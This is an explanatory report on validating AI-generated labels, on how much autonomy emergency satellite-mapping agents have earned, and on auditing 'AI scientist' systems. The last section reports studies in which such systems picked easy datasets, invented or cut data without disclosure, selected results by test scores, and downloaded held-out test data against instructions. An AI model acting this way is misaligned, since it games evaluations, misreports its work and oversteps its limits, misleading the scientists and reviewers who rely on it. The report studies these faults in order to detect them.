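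Nakamura and colleagues conclude, with good evidence, that many apparent model errors come from unclear texts or instructions. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. They suggest that researchers use disagreement between models to find borderline texts, have people read those, and improve the instructions before labelling the full set. If some texts remain unclear, researchers can report a range. For example, if 30% of texts are clearly positive and 10% are unclear, the share of positives is between 30% and 40%.

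This doesn't show whether conclusions based on the newer models' labels are sound. The study compared labels, and a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other while making most of its mistakes in one group. The human standard was also fairly low, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had no training or practice on the tasks. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed and still found many wrong conclusions, so unclear texts can't fully explain the older models' errors.

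### Correcting an average

If people check a random sample of records, researchers can use the results to correct a statistic for all records. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) credits the method, prediction-powered inference, to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For an average or a share, the estimate is

corrected estimate = model's average over all records + average of (human label − model label) over the checked sample.

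Suppose a model labels 10,000 records and marks 40% as positive. People check a random 400 and find 32 false positives and eight misses. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative, each false positive contributes −1 to the correction and each miss contributes +1:

0.40 + (8 − 32) / 400 = 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34.

The corrected share is 34%. The method works even if the model is badly biased, because the random sample measures the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty with yes-or-no labels:

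variance = p(1 − p) / N + (d − b²) / n.

Here p is the share that the model marks positive, N is the number of records it labels, and n is the number that people check. The share of checked records with a wrong model label is d, or 40 of 400, and b is the average difference of 0.06. This gives

0.24 / 10,000 + (0.10 − 0.0036) / 400 ≈ 0.000265.

The square root is 0.0163, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would also give an estimate of about 34%, but with a margin of 4.6 points. Without the model, people would have to label about 850 records to get a margin of 3.2 points.

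A poor model can make the estimate worse. The corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone only if d − b² is smaller than the variance of the human labels, which is 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.22, in this example. The model can be wrong on roughly one record in five and still help. For a category that applies to just 5% of records, the limit is about one in 20, and many models will exceed it. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a later version of the method that gives the model's labels an adjustable weight, so that a poor model can count for less.

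Comparing groups requires people to check many more records. Suppose the 10,000 records come from two districts of equal size, and people check 200 in each. Researchers have to correct each district's estimate separately, since the model may make different mistakes in each. The margin for the difference between the districts is then about 6.4 points. Without any correction, the margin would appear to be 1.9 points. The corrected analysis would usually miss a real difference of four points, which helps explain why the corrected methods in Baumann and colleagues' test missed so many real differences. The uncorrected analysis is more likely to report a difference, but its margin doesn't include the labelling errors.

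### Finding no errors

If people check n randomly chosen records and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 records with no errors, for example, the rate is probably below 1%.

The rule is based on the chance that n random records are all correct, which is (1 − r)ⁿ if the true error rate is r. With an error rate of 1% and 300 records, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make an error-free sample less likely.

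In one year, the bureau's model assigned around 1.1 million codes, 92% of the total, so even a 1% error rate would mean about 11,000 wrong codes.

The rule assumes that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 records shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Checkers who can see the model's label may miss more than half. Experts often disagree about the right code in the bureau's survey, so a sample with no disputed codes would be a reason to doubt that the checkers had looked closely.

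When a sample does contain errors, the margin of error depends mainly on the number of records checked. If about 10% of labels are wrong, checking 100 random records gives the error rate to within about six percentage points, and checking 400 gives it to within about three, so halving the margin takes four times as many records. As with CAT's sample for missing themes, the total number of records makes almost no difference once it is much larger than the sample.

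### Random checks and targeted checks

To fix as many errors as possible, people should check the lowest-scoring records first. In the example with 1,000 records, the 100 with scores below 0.70 contain 50 errors, while a random 100 would contain about ten. But neither the correction nor the rule of three works if people check only doubtful records.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* explains that the correction removes the model's bias because the checked sample and the full set have the same expected model average. This no longer holds when people check only the records with the lowest scores, because those records are not typical. For example, if they checked the 400 lowest-scoring of the 10,000 records and found 120 false positives and 20 misses, the correction would subtract 25 points from the model's 40% and give 15%, when the true share is about 34%.

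Finding no errors in a sample of low-scoring records is reassuring about the rest only if errors are concentrated among low-scoring records, and people can't know that without checking some high-scoring ones.

Researchers can favour doubtful records and still get a valid estimate if every record has a known chance of selection above zero. They then count each checked record in proportion to the number it represents. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records are doubtful and 9,000 are not, and people check a random 200 from each group. Each doubtful record then stands for five, and each confident one for 45. If 80 of the doubtful records and two of the confident ones are wrong, the estimated number of errors is

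80 × 5 + 2 × 45 = 490,

or 4.9% of all records. Without the weights, the same checks would suggest an error rate of 20.5%.

The estimate of 90 errors among the confident records is based on only two errors found, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 320. Checking more of the confident records would narrow that range but leave less time for fixing the doubtful ones.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. People first label a random batch, and a second model learns from it which groups have the largest language model errors. Later batches concentrate on those groups, with weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Such refinements may not be worth much effort, however, because in Baumann and colleagues' tests, how researchers chose records to check mattered far less than how they used the results.

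The bureau's staff already code the low-scoring records, but this reveals nothing about errors in the codes that the model assigns by itself. Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the model on them. If experts recoded a random 400 of the records with automatic occupation codes each year, without seeing the model's answers, they could measure the error rate to within about four percentage points. They might also notice the next change in the records that nobody had thought to search for by keyword.

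## Satellite maps for emergencies: how much autonomy the evidence supports

After a flood, wildfire or earthquake, officials need to know where the damage is so they can decide where to send rescue teams and aid. Analysts usually work this out from satellite images, and AI agents can now attempt the same job. For a flood, an agent has to find images from before and after it, line them up, mark the newly flooded areas, and compare these with maps of roads, buildings and population.

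A statistics office has time to pass doubtful records to its staff, but rescue teams act on an emergency map within hours. If the map shows a flooded road as open, they could be badly delayed. Angelidis and colleagues therefore consider a wrong map presented with confidence more harmful than a late map or no map.

The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service produces such maps on request. Both the provider that makes a map and an independent body must check its quality, including whether features are correctly labelled and located. Donezar Hoyos, Albizua Huarte and Amezketa Lizarraga describe a separate Validation Service alongside the rapid mapping, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2022) gives it the task of ensuring the quality of the service's products. Maps that analysts make in a hurry are still an imperfect standard. Spasenovic and Carrion (2019)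 note in *Quality Check of Crisis Maps Produced over Five Years by Copernicus EMS* that quality can drop when a map has to go out on time.

### What twelve benchmarks measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Angelidis and colleagues reanalysed the published results of twelve benchmarks for agents that work with satellite images or digital maps. Only one used repeated runs, and none checked whether an agent's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Three included requests that the agent could not answer from the data. In the other nine, an agent gets no credit for declining a request, so it scores no worse by guessing.

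The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and newer ones have replaced many of them, which affects some findings more than others. The largest gap between finishing a task and doing it correctly comes from GPT-4o, an old model. In an agent framework called Magentic, it completed 79.7% of 2,000 requests, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. In a case study of an earthquake in Turkey, every agent running GPT-4o or its smaller version completed all the tasks, but the share of correct tool calls ranged from 58% to 96%.

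A tool call counted as correct only if it had the right settings and came in the expected order. Language models wrote the reference sequences, and people checked only some of them. Some of the gap may therefore come from agents that approached the task in a different but valid way.

DORA, a more recent benchmark, has 515 tasks based on 45 disasters. It tested agents using models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared them with an expert's sequence of steps, which used the same image-analysis tools and gave the right answer in 80.5% of tasks. The table shows how far the best of five agents fell short of that sequence.

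| Tool calls in the expert's sequence | Tasks | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 |
| 6–7 | 92 | 19 |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 |

On the longest tasks, the best agent was right at most 44% of the time, even if the expert's sequence never failed. Length may not be the only cause, because longer tasks may also need more difficult data. DORA's top agent scored 59% on tasks with ordinary optical images but 34% on tasks that also required radar.

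Approving a plan in advance would prevent few of these errors. When DORA gave three agents the expert's order of tools, their rate of exact matches to that order rose by 26 to 29 points, but their final accuracy rose by only one to four. The most common error, at 38.5%, was to give a tool the wrong intermediate result. For example, an agent might count the buildings near a river's normal course instead of those in the newly flooded area. The plan would correctly include a building count, and the report would contain a believable number. To notice the mistake, an analyst would have to see which layer the agent used for the count.

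### Declining a request

Sometimes the available data do not allow any agent to make the map. Cloud or smoke may cover the area, the image may be too coarse to show individual houses, or there may have been no satellite pass since the event. Ordinary cameras also capture little at night. In these cases the agent should decline to answer, which is called abstention.

The most accurate models were not always the best at declining unanswerable tasks. In GeoBenchX, a benchmark with 123 answerable and 79 unanswerable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on the answerable tasks, 55%, but declined only 17% of the unanswerable ones. o4-mini scored 51% and declined 90%. However, it also declined about 23% of the answerable tasks, so its high rate partly reflects a general tendency to refuse.

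Across the three benchmarks with unanswerable requests, the correlations between accuracy and correct refusals were −0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, and none was statistically significant. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict abstention, but each correlation is based on only eight to 11 models, so the results don't rule out a link. They do show that a service can't assume that an accurate agent will also decline requests it can't answer.

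Letting an agent retry can make this problem worse. On UnivEARTH, a set of yes-or-no questions about changes seen from space, Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially answered 40% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and gave no valid answer to the rest. After two rounds of correcting its own work, it answered 64.5% correctly and 26% wrongly. About 70% of the new answers were correct, roughly the same share as before. Retrying would give a service more usable answers, but it would also replace some obvious failures with wrong answers.

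Angelidis and colleagues also want agents to carry uncertainty through to the final figures. Software could mark both the areas that are probably flooded and all those that may be, and the report could then give a range for the number of people affected. The statistical method they suggest, conformal prediction, guarantees its error rate only on average over many images, so the true number for an unusual flood could still fall outside the range.

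### The chance that several runs are all correct

A single score also hides whether an agent gets the same request right every time. The measure that Angelidis and colleagues propose, written pass^k, is the probability that k independent runs of a task are all correct. If an evaluator runs the task n times and c runs are correct, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

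Suppose an agent maps the same flood five times and gets it right four times. Its accuracy is 80%. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them avoid the failed run:

pass^3 = C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4 / 10 = 40%.

Evaluators then average this over all tasks. An agent that gets four runs in five right on every task has an accuracy of 80% but a pass^3 of 40%. Another agent, which always gets the same 80 tasks in 100 right and the other 20 wrong, has the same accuracy but a pass^3 of 80%.

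The second agent is easier to manage if its failures share a feature, such as mountainous terrain, because a service can send requests with that feature to analysts. Any map from the first agent could be wrong, but repeated runs would often differ and expose the problem. Comparing runs wouldn't help with the second agent's errors, or with those of the planning tool Extract.

Choosing between agents also requires repeated runs. DORA's six best models are within 2.6 points of each other on a single run, and in the one benchmark with repeated runs, the reported spread in a model's score averaged 2.4 points either way.

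### A ladder of autonomy and its tests

Angelidis and colleagues adapt the five user roles described earlier to emergency mapping and attach a standard of evidence to each.

| Person's role | What the agent does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds images and answers simple look-ups | It reports when no suitable image exists |
| Collaborator | Drafts a product, such as a flood outline, for an analyst to edit | Accuracy of the product, and a map of its uncertainty |
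| Consultant | Runs a workflow of several steps with checkpoints | Reliable repeat runs on past emergencies, and useful abstention |
| Approver | Produces a finished map for a person to approve | Agreement with analysts during live events, and claims that hold up when someone reruns the evidence |
| Observer | Acts without approval | Continuous monitoring, and only for minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images |

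An agent moves up one role at a time by passing a series of tests, and moves down again if it fails.

| Stage | How it works | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The agent does each task five times, including versions that it can't answer | Stable results and enough abstention |
| Replay | It maps past emergencies, and evaluators compare its maps with those that analysts delivered | Differences within the service's quality tolerance |
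| Shadow running | It works during live emergencies, but nobody releases its maps | Continued agreement with analysts across types of disaster |
| Supervised use | Its maps go through the normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| Conditional autonomy | It does minor tasks alone | The service withdraws permission if performance drifts |

Each service would set its own pass marks. According to Angelidis and colleagues, no agent has formally passed even the first stage, because no benchmark reports both pass^k and abstention, and nobody has published a replay or shadow study. They conclude that the evidence supports only assistive roles (the first two in the table), and those only partly.

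That conclusion is sensible for maps that guide rescue teams. A service needs positive evidence that agents are reliable before it releases a map with less checking, even though missing tests don't prove that they are unreliable. Under this restriction, an agent in the second role may still draft the whole flood outline.

The tests have some weak points. In the replay stage, an agent could fail because its map is more accurate than the rushed analyst map it is compared with. Shadow running is a better comparison if the analysts don't see the agent's maps. But Angelidis and colleagues also want this stage to measure how much time analysts save, which would require some analysts to work from the agent's drafts. A service should therefore use one group of analysts for the comparison and another to measure time saved.

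As with the planning reports that officers approved unchanged, few rejections in the supervised stage would be weak evidence of quality unless the service also planted some errors. Rerunning the agent's calculation also won't reveal that it used an image from the wrong week, because the result will be the same wrong area. An analyst can catch this mistake by checking the image's date, which the agent has to supply with each claim.

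### Google's newer agent

Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (October 2026) tested some of these concerns with newer models in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*. They describe an agent that plans an analysis and then loads the tools it needs, such as satellite archives, flood forecasts and population statistics. They compared it with simpler versions running on the same Gemini model.

The main test, GeoExpertQueries, has open-ended questions based on real uses. One asks for the damage from the 2022 floods in Pakistan, with flooded land separated from destroyed buildings, and for a comparison with poverty maps to decide who should get reconstruction grants first. For each question, three specialists who hadn't seen the agent's tools wrote down how they would do the analysis. One language model merged their workflows, and another scored the agent against the merged version. The agent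 gets credit for any approach a specialist would accept, whereas the older comparison of tool calls penalized valid alternatives.

The table gives the scores with Gemini 3.8 Flash. All scores run from 0 to 100, but the benchmarks are scored differently, so scores in different rows aren't comparable.

| Benchmark | Model alone | With web search, maps and code | With Google's specialist tools | Full agent |
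|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoExpertQueries, all 76 test questions | 0.0 | 3.3 | 52.2 | 62.7 |
| GeoExpertQueries, 35 on hazards and crises | 0.0 | 1.0 | 45.6 | 66.0 |
| GeoKTools | 40.5 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| CBGB | 12.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| UnivEARTH | 93.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |

The specialist tools accounted for most of the improvement, but planning added 20 points on questions about hazards and crises. Without planning, the model began a third of its runs on those questions by loading only web search, and most of these runs never reached a proper analysis. DORA's hints about tool order had helped much less, probably because those agents were already using the right kind of tool. Planning did not improve overall results with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed its plans more rigidly.

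The agent also did well on tasks that need several kinds of tool. On GeoKTools, it scored 91, 85, 82 and 89 as the number of tool types rose from one to four. These scores don't show whether long tasks are less reliable, because a long task can use one type of tool many times. The questions were also built around operations that Google's tools support. On CBGB, which outside researchers wrote, the score fell from 98 on easy questions to 78 on difficult ones.

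Slonim and colleagues ran every question three times, so they have the data for pass^3. They report only how much the overall score varied, which was 2.5 points on GeoExpertQueries. A steady total can hide a lot of variation in individual answers. If the agent had a 50% chance on each of 15 questions and always gave the same result on the other 61, the total would typically vary by

√(15 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 76 ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

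This model treats each answer as right or wrong, while the real scoring allows partial credit. Still, it shows that the reported variation could occur even if the agent's success on one question in five depended on chance.

The evaluation can't show how well the agent abstains. By default, the agent declines when it lacks the necessary data, but Slonim and colleagues told it to work in "best effort" mode, in which it uses the closest substitute and reports the substitution. They wanted to test its analysis rather than the coverage of its data, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But in an emergency, aid could go to the wrong place if the agent substituted the population of a whole district for that of the flooded area and the reader missed the note. They also removed 31 clearly unanswerable questions from the original 132. Running the agent on those 31 in its default mode would be an easy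 first test of abstention.

The scores on the open-ended questions also measure whether the agent took suitable steps, not whether its final map was right. In a check of 69 runs, the automatic scores agreed with three specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other, but the specialists were also judging the steps. Slonim and colleagues call the output a first draft for experts to review and build on. This matches Angelidis and colleagues' second role, in which an analyst edits the agent's draft. The newer results strengthen the case for using agents in that role, but they aren't evidence for giving agents more autonomy.

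A model tested on a past emergency may already know what happened. On UnivEARTH, the model alone scored 94 without any satellite data, because the questions come from published NASA articles that state the findings. A model might likewise know from news reports which towns a famous flood reached. The archives also change, and four reference answers in CBGB had gone out of date, some because satellite images were reprocessed and one because a boundary was redrawn. A fair replay would use emergencies that happened after the model's training, with the images that analysts had at the time. Shadow running during live events avoids both problems.

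### Approval by risk or by rule

ANASSA (Papantoniou and Hilton, September 2026) is a design for groups of agents that analyse spatial data. A person can review and approve the plan before the agents carry it out, and the results before their release. Whether this approval is required depends on risk and policy. High-consequence work needs a person's authorisation, while lower-risk work may go ahead within limits approved in advance if it passes automatic checks and the system logs the decision.

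A month later, *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) reported on a working version that assessed hazards along a freight route. It required both approvals and stopped until it had them. The two descriptions are compatible if the operator treated all this work as high-consequence. But under the September design, whoever sets the risk levels determines whether a person will see a particular map, so the fact that ANASSA includes human approval doesn't guarantee that someone will.

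In the three-month trial, the time from setting an objective to an approved decision, including the approvals themselves, was 60% shorter than with the previous manual process. The share of claims in published results that were unsupported fell by 25%. The actual rates are confidential, but a fall from 8% to 6%, for example, would be a 25% reduction. The trial had no control group, and the system changed while the trial was running.

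Papantoniou and Hilton didn't record how often reviewers rejected or changed anything, or how long each approval took, so we can't tell whether the mandatory approvals prevented serious errors or were a formality. An emergency service that tries a similar system should record both from the first day.

### Steps that need no agent

*Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (Munir, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) argues that many steps in satellite analysis don't need an agent. These include reprojection (converting an image from one map coordinate system to another), correcting for the atmosphere, cutting a large image into tiles, and running a trained detector over thousands of images. Such steps need to run consistently, and ordinary software can do that. The agent can choose the type of sensor, the area and the dates, and pass the routine work to that software.

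Leaving routine steps to an agent is risky because errors can spread unnoticed. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAgentBench*, point out that a sound plan can fail at run time because two layers use different coordinate systems. If the run stops, someone can fix the error. But in an example from Munir and colleagues, an agent estimating a flooded area mismatches dates and coordinate systems, converts units wrongly, and still reaches a plausible figure.

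Fixed software also reduces the number of places where an agent can go wrong. In the earlier calculation with independent errors, about 60% of ten-step runs were free of errors when each step was right 95% of the time. If software takes over seven of the ten steps in a flood map and gets each right 99.9% of the time, the share rises to

0.95³ × 0.999⁷ ≈ 85%.

Most of the remaining errors would be in the agent's choice of images, area and dates. Software can correctly reproject the wrong image, so an analyst still needs to check these three choices. In an emergency, this is more manageable than following ten steps of code, particularly if the agent displays the chosen images beside the finished map.

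## AI systems that run whole studies: checking the paper or checking the logs

In the mapping cases, a person asks the question and an agent works out the answer. "AI scientist" systems also choose what to investigate. Given a broad goal and some data, they propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, analyse the results and write a paper. The scientist who set the goal may not see any of this work until the paper is finished.

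Such papers can pass peer review. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), in 2025 reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from Autoscience Institute, without knowing who or what had written them. Carl had some human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that people must verify Carl's work before the experiments, before the writing and once the paper is finished. Other systems complete the whole process without human help.

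Reviewers mostly read the paper, which is a short account of a lot of work. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, runs for up to 12 hours, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers on average. At two seconds a line, a reviewer would need over 23 hours to read the code alone.

### Four faults in an invented task

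Luo and colleagues tested what can go wrong between giving an AI system a research goal and receiving its paper. They invented a machine-learning problem, so that no model could have learned the answers during training, and gave it to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is labelled "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples and then labels new rows correctly.

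Researchers normally fit a method on training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end.

To test whether the systems would pick easy datasets, Luo and colleagues asked them to choose four from a list of 20, which covered five levels of difficulty. The datasets had meaningless names and were listed in random order, with the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. A random choice would do this about once in 4,845 attempts. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its selections from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the list left out the previous scores. Readers of the resulting paper would see four plausible datasets but not how the system had chosen them.

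To detect peeking at the test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would match only about 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They found no peeking in 20 runs of each system. However, two Agent Laboratory runs and five The AI Scientist v2 runs used only part of the supplied data or made up new data. Agent Laboratory's papers didn't disclose this, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either.

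Four of those seven runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. Anyone who knew about the flipped labels would reject such a score at once, but readers of an ordinary paper don't know the highest possible score and might take it for a breakthrough. A change of data also doesn't always produce a suspicious score. One of Agent Laboratory's runs scored 66% on data it had invented, which was below the limit of 70%.

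The researchers also defined two equally sensible measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They mislabelled some test rows so that one measure came out lower, and checked which one the systems reported. Neither system consistently chose the higher-scoring measure, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used another, such as F1.

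The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which result to report. Both try several versions of a study, and an internal scoring step with access to the test results picks the one to develop further or write up. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five versions each. In each project, the version with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. They then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged.

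| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the scoring step ignored the test results, reversing them would change nothing. The reversal does create some odd combinations. A version that does well on validation data but badly on test data may have a bug, so avoiding it isn't always wrong. But about half the time, The AI Scientist v2 chose the version with the worst validation result because it had the best test result, which is harder to defend.

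The harm depends on the size of the test set and the number of attempts. Suppose five methods are all right 70% of the time, and their scores vary independently. On 500 test cases, the typical chance variation in each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points,

and the best of the five scores will average about 72.4%. With 20 methods it will average about 73.8%. With 10,000 test cases, as in Luo and colleagues' data, the best of five will average only 70.5%. An AI system can try many more versions than a person would, and the paper may mention only the winner.

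### What an auditor found in the paper and in the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and gave the auditor instructions for finding that fault. They gave it only the paper in one condition, and the paper, code and trace logs in the other.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
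|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test result | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. Logs and code raised its F1 from 0.48 to 0.75.

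Since the auditor was a language model, these figures don't measure what human reviewers would find. An experienced reviewer might have questioned a perfect score. For some faults, though, nobody could have done much better from the paper alone. For example, the two systems rarely or never used test data in training, so the researchers inserted that fault by changing the code and editing the logs to match. If they didn't also change the paper, it contained no trace of the fault. The 51% therefore partly reflects where they put the faults, but an undisclosed change of dataset in a real study can't be detected from the paper either.

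False alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because far fewer than half of real papers may have a given fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers do. The auditor would find 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of its flags would be right. If a journal checked for all four faults, a paper with none of them would have about a 77% chance of at least one flag, assuming the false alarms are independent.

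Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. This seems right, since the files already exist and a reviewer with a specific doubt can look up the answer. But someone still has to examine the files, and with this auditor, people would have to follow up on flags for most papers.

### Human reviewers with an audit agent

A small test with people suggests that better tools can help. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a record of every action, along with the code and data at that point. A separate "audit agent" searches these records, answers a scientist's questions and points to the evidence.

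The researchers inserted errors into a paper so that it misstated what the code or logs showed, and gave eight people an hour each to find them. The four who had only the paper and the code found one error between them, an average of 0.25 each. The other four, who also had the saved records and an audit agent, found an average of 3.5 each.

Each group had only four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The second group also received both the records and the agent, so the test can't separate their effects. A third group with the records but no agent would have done that, and would also have shown whether people can use raw logs at all in an hour. The inserted errors were also well suited to an audit agent, which can look up a number in the records and compare it with the paper. That comparison would not catch a badly designed analysis that the paper reports accurately.

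The participants questioned what the agent told them. One used a figure in the paper to challenge an error the agent had flagged, and the agent withdrew the claim.

How a system organises its logs also matters. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each of three reports, one each by DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent. They changed half of the claims to make the results look better and asked AI auditors to find the changes. The auditors reached an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and a 2026 model, GPT-5.6-Sol, but only 0.27 with the report alone.

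Auditors using the other systems' records missed more. Only three of six noticed that the Kosmos report gave a coverage figure of 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%, because the summary they found only pointed to another file with the true number. The coding agent's report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves. It measures whether a report matches its records, not whether the science is sound.

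In a public test of protein prediction, two newer systems took test information from the web. Kosmos retrieved the labels and scores, and DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. Luo and colleagues had looked for this behavior and not found it, but they had invented their task, so its answers weren't on the internet. DiscoveryAgent's download would have appeared in the finished paper only as a good score, but an audit agent traced the download to a particular round of the work. The researchers went back to the state saved at the end of round 5, blocked the web addresses and continued from there.

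### When repeated studies disagree

Even a careful audit of one run can't show whether another run would have reached the same result. In five of Luo and colleagues' runs, Agent Laboratory had the same task and the same proportion of flipped labels, but it reported test accuracies of 49.8%, 49.8%, 50.2%, 53.6% and 77.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Each of the five papers could describe its own run accurately, yet four would suggest that the rule is almost impossible to learn, and the fifth that a method had nearly learned it.

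Different systems can also get different results from the same data. Queen and colleagues gave several AI systems about 40,000 records of stars that vary in brightness and asked for a program to sort them into seven types. The average accuracy across the types ranged from 63% for The AI Scientist v2 to 86% for DiscoveryAgent, with Kosmos at 85%. A common test set shows which of these programs works best, but no test set can show which of two AI-written papers is right about, for example, why house insurance has become less affordable. A scientist can still run the study several times and see whether the conclusion holds, which takes computing time but very little reading.

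### Choosing which papers to read

An AI system can write papers faster than people can review them. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) started on 12 February 2026 and ran for more than 417 hours, producing over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that helps people decide which of these papers to examine.

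The tool maps the first 103 papers, placing those on similar topics close together. Each point's colour shows the paper's score from an automated reviewer, and its size shows how much the paper differs from the others. Other charts show which weaknesses the automated reviews mention, which occur together, and how they change over time. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical testing. The scores alone were of limited use for choosing papers because about three-quarters fell between 5 and 6.

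To avoid the long logs, the tool uses only the papers and their reviews, so it can show only the weaknesses that an automated reviewer noticed. A paper based on undisclosed synthetic data could score well and appear on the map as a promising result. Pal and Mueller don't claim that the tool validates findings. They leave that to the experts who use it to decide where to look.

Those experts should also check the code and logs of a few papers chosen at random, whatever their scores. This is practical for FARS, which publishes its code and intermediate files.

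### What scientists say they want to check

In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists. Several said they already compare AI answers with the original publications. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. A finished paper rarely lists the sources that were left out, so much of this information is available only in the logs, if it was recorded at all. The interviews also covered privacy, bias and who is accountable for the results.

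The scientists disagreed about what to keep under human control. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. But describing methods is less routine than it sounds, and Agent Laboratory failed to do it when it swapped or cut its data without reporting the change.

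All 17 interviewees worked in the United States and belonged to a network that Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, so they may be more interested in AI than most scientists. Ai2 calls the study exploratory and doesn't present it as a survey of scientific opinion. Even if the 17 had been chosen at random, about one scientist in six could share a concern that none of them raised. The interviews provide a useful list of things to check, but they can't show how many scientists want each one.

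*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one request in three, and more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, which this figure would not include.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the result

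In one particle-physics study, people had to approve the analysis before anyone knew what it would show. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, had an agent repeat a published simulation of Higgs boson decays at a future collider to calculate I₃, a number that physicists use to test for quantum correlations between particles. The researchers divided the work as follows:

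| Stage | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the material | Reconstructs the method and lists whatever is unclear | Sets the objective, sources and restrictions |
| Theory | Writes the calculation and tests it | Requires validation from first principles and rejects convenient adjustments |
| Simulation | Builds and tests the chain of programs | Authorises large runs and major changes of settings |
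| Unexpected results | Proposes explanations and ways to test them | Approves the fixed definitions and judges whether a test makes physical sense |
| Paper | Organises the results and drafts descriptions | Chooses the claims and approves the text |

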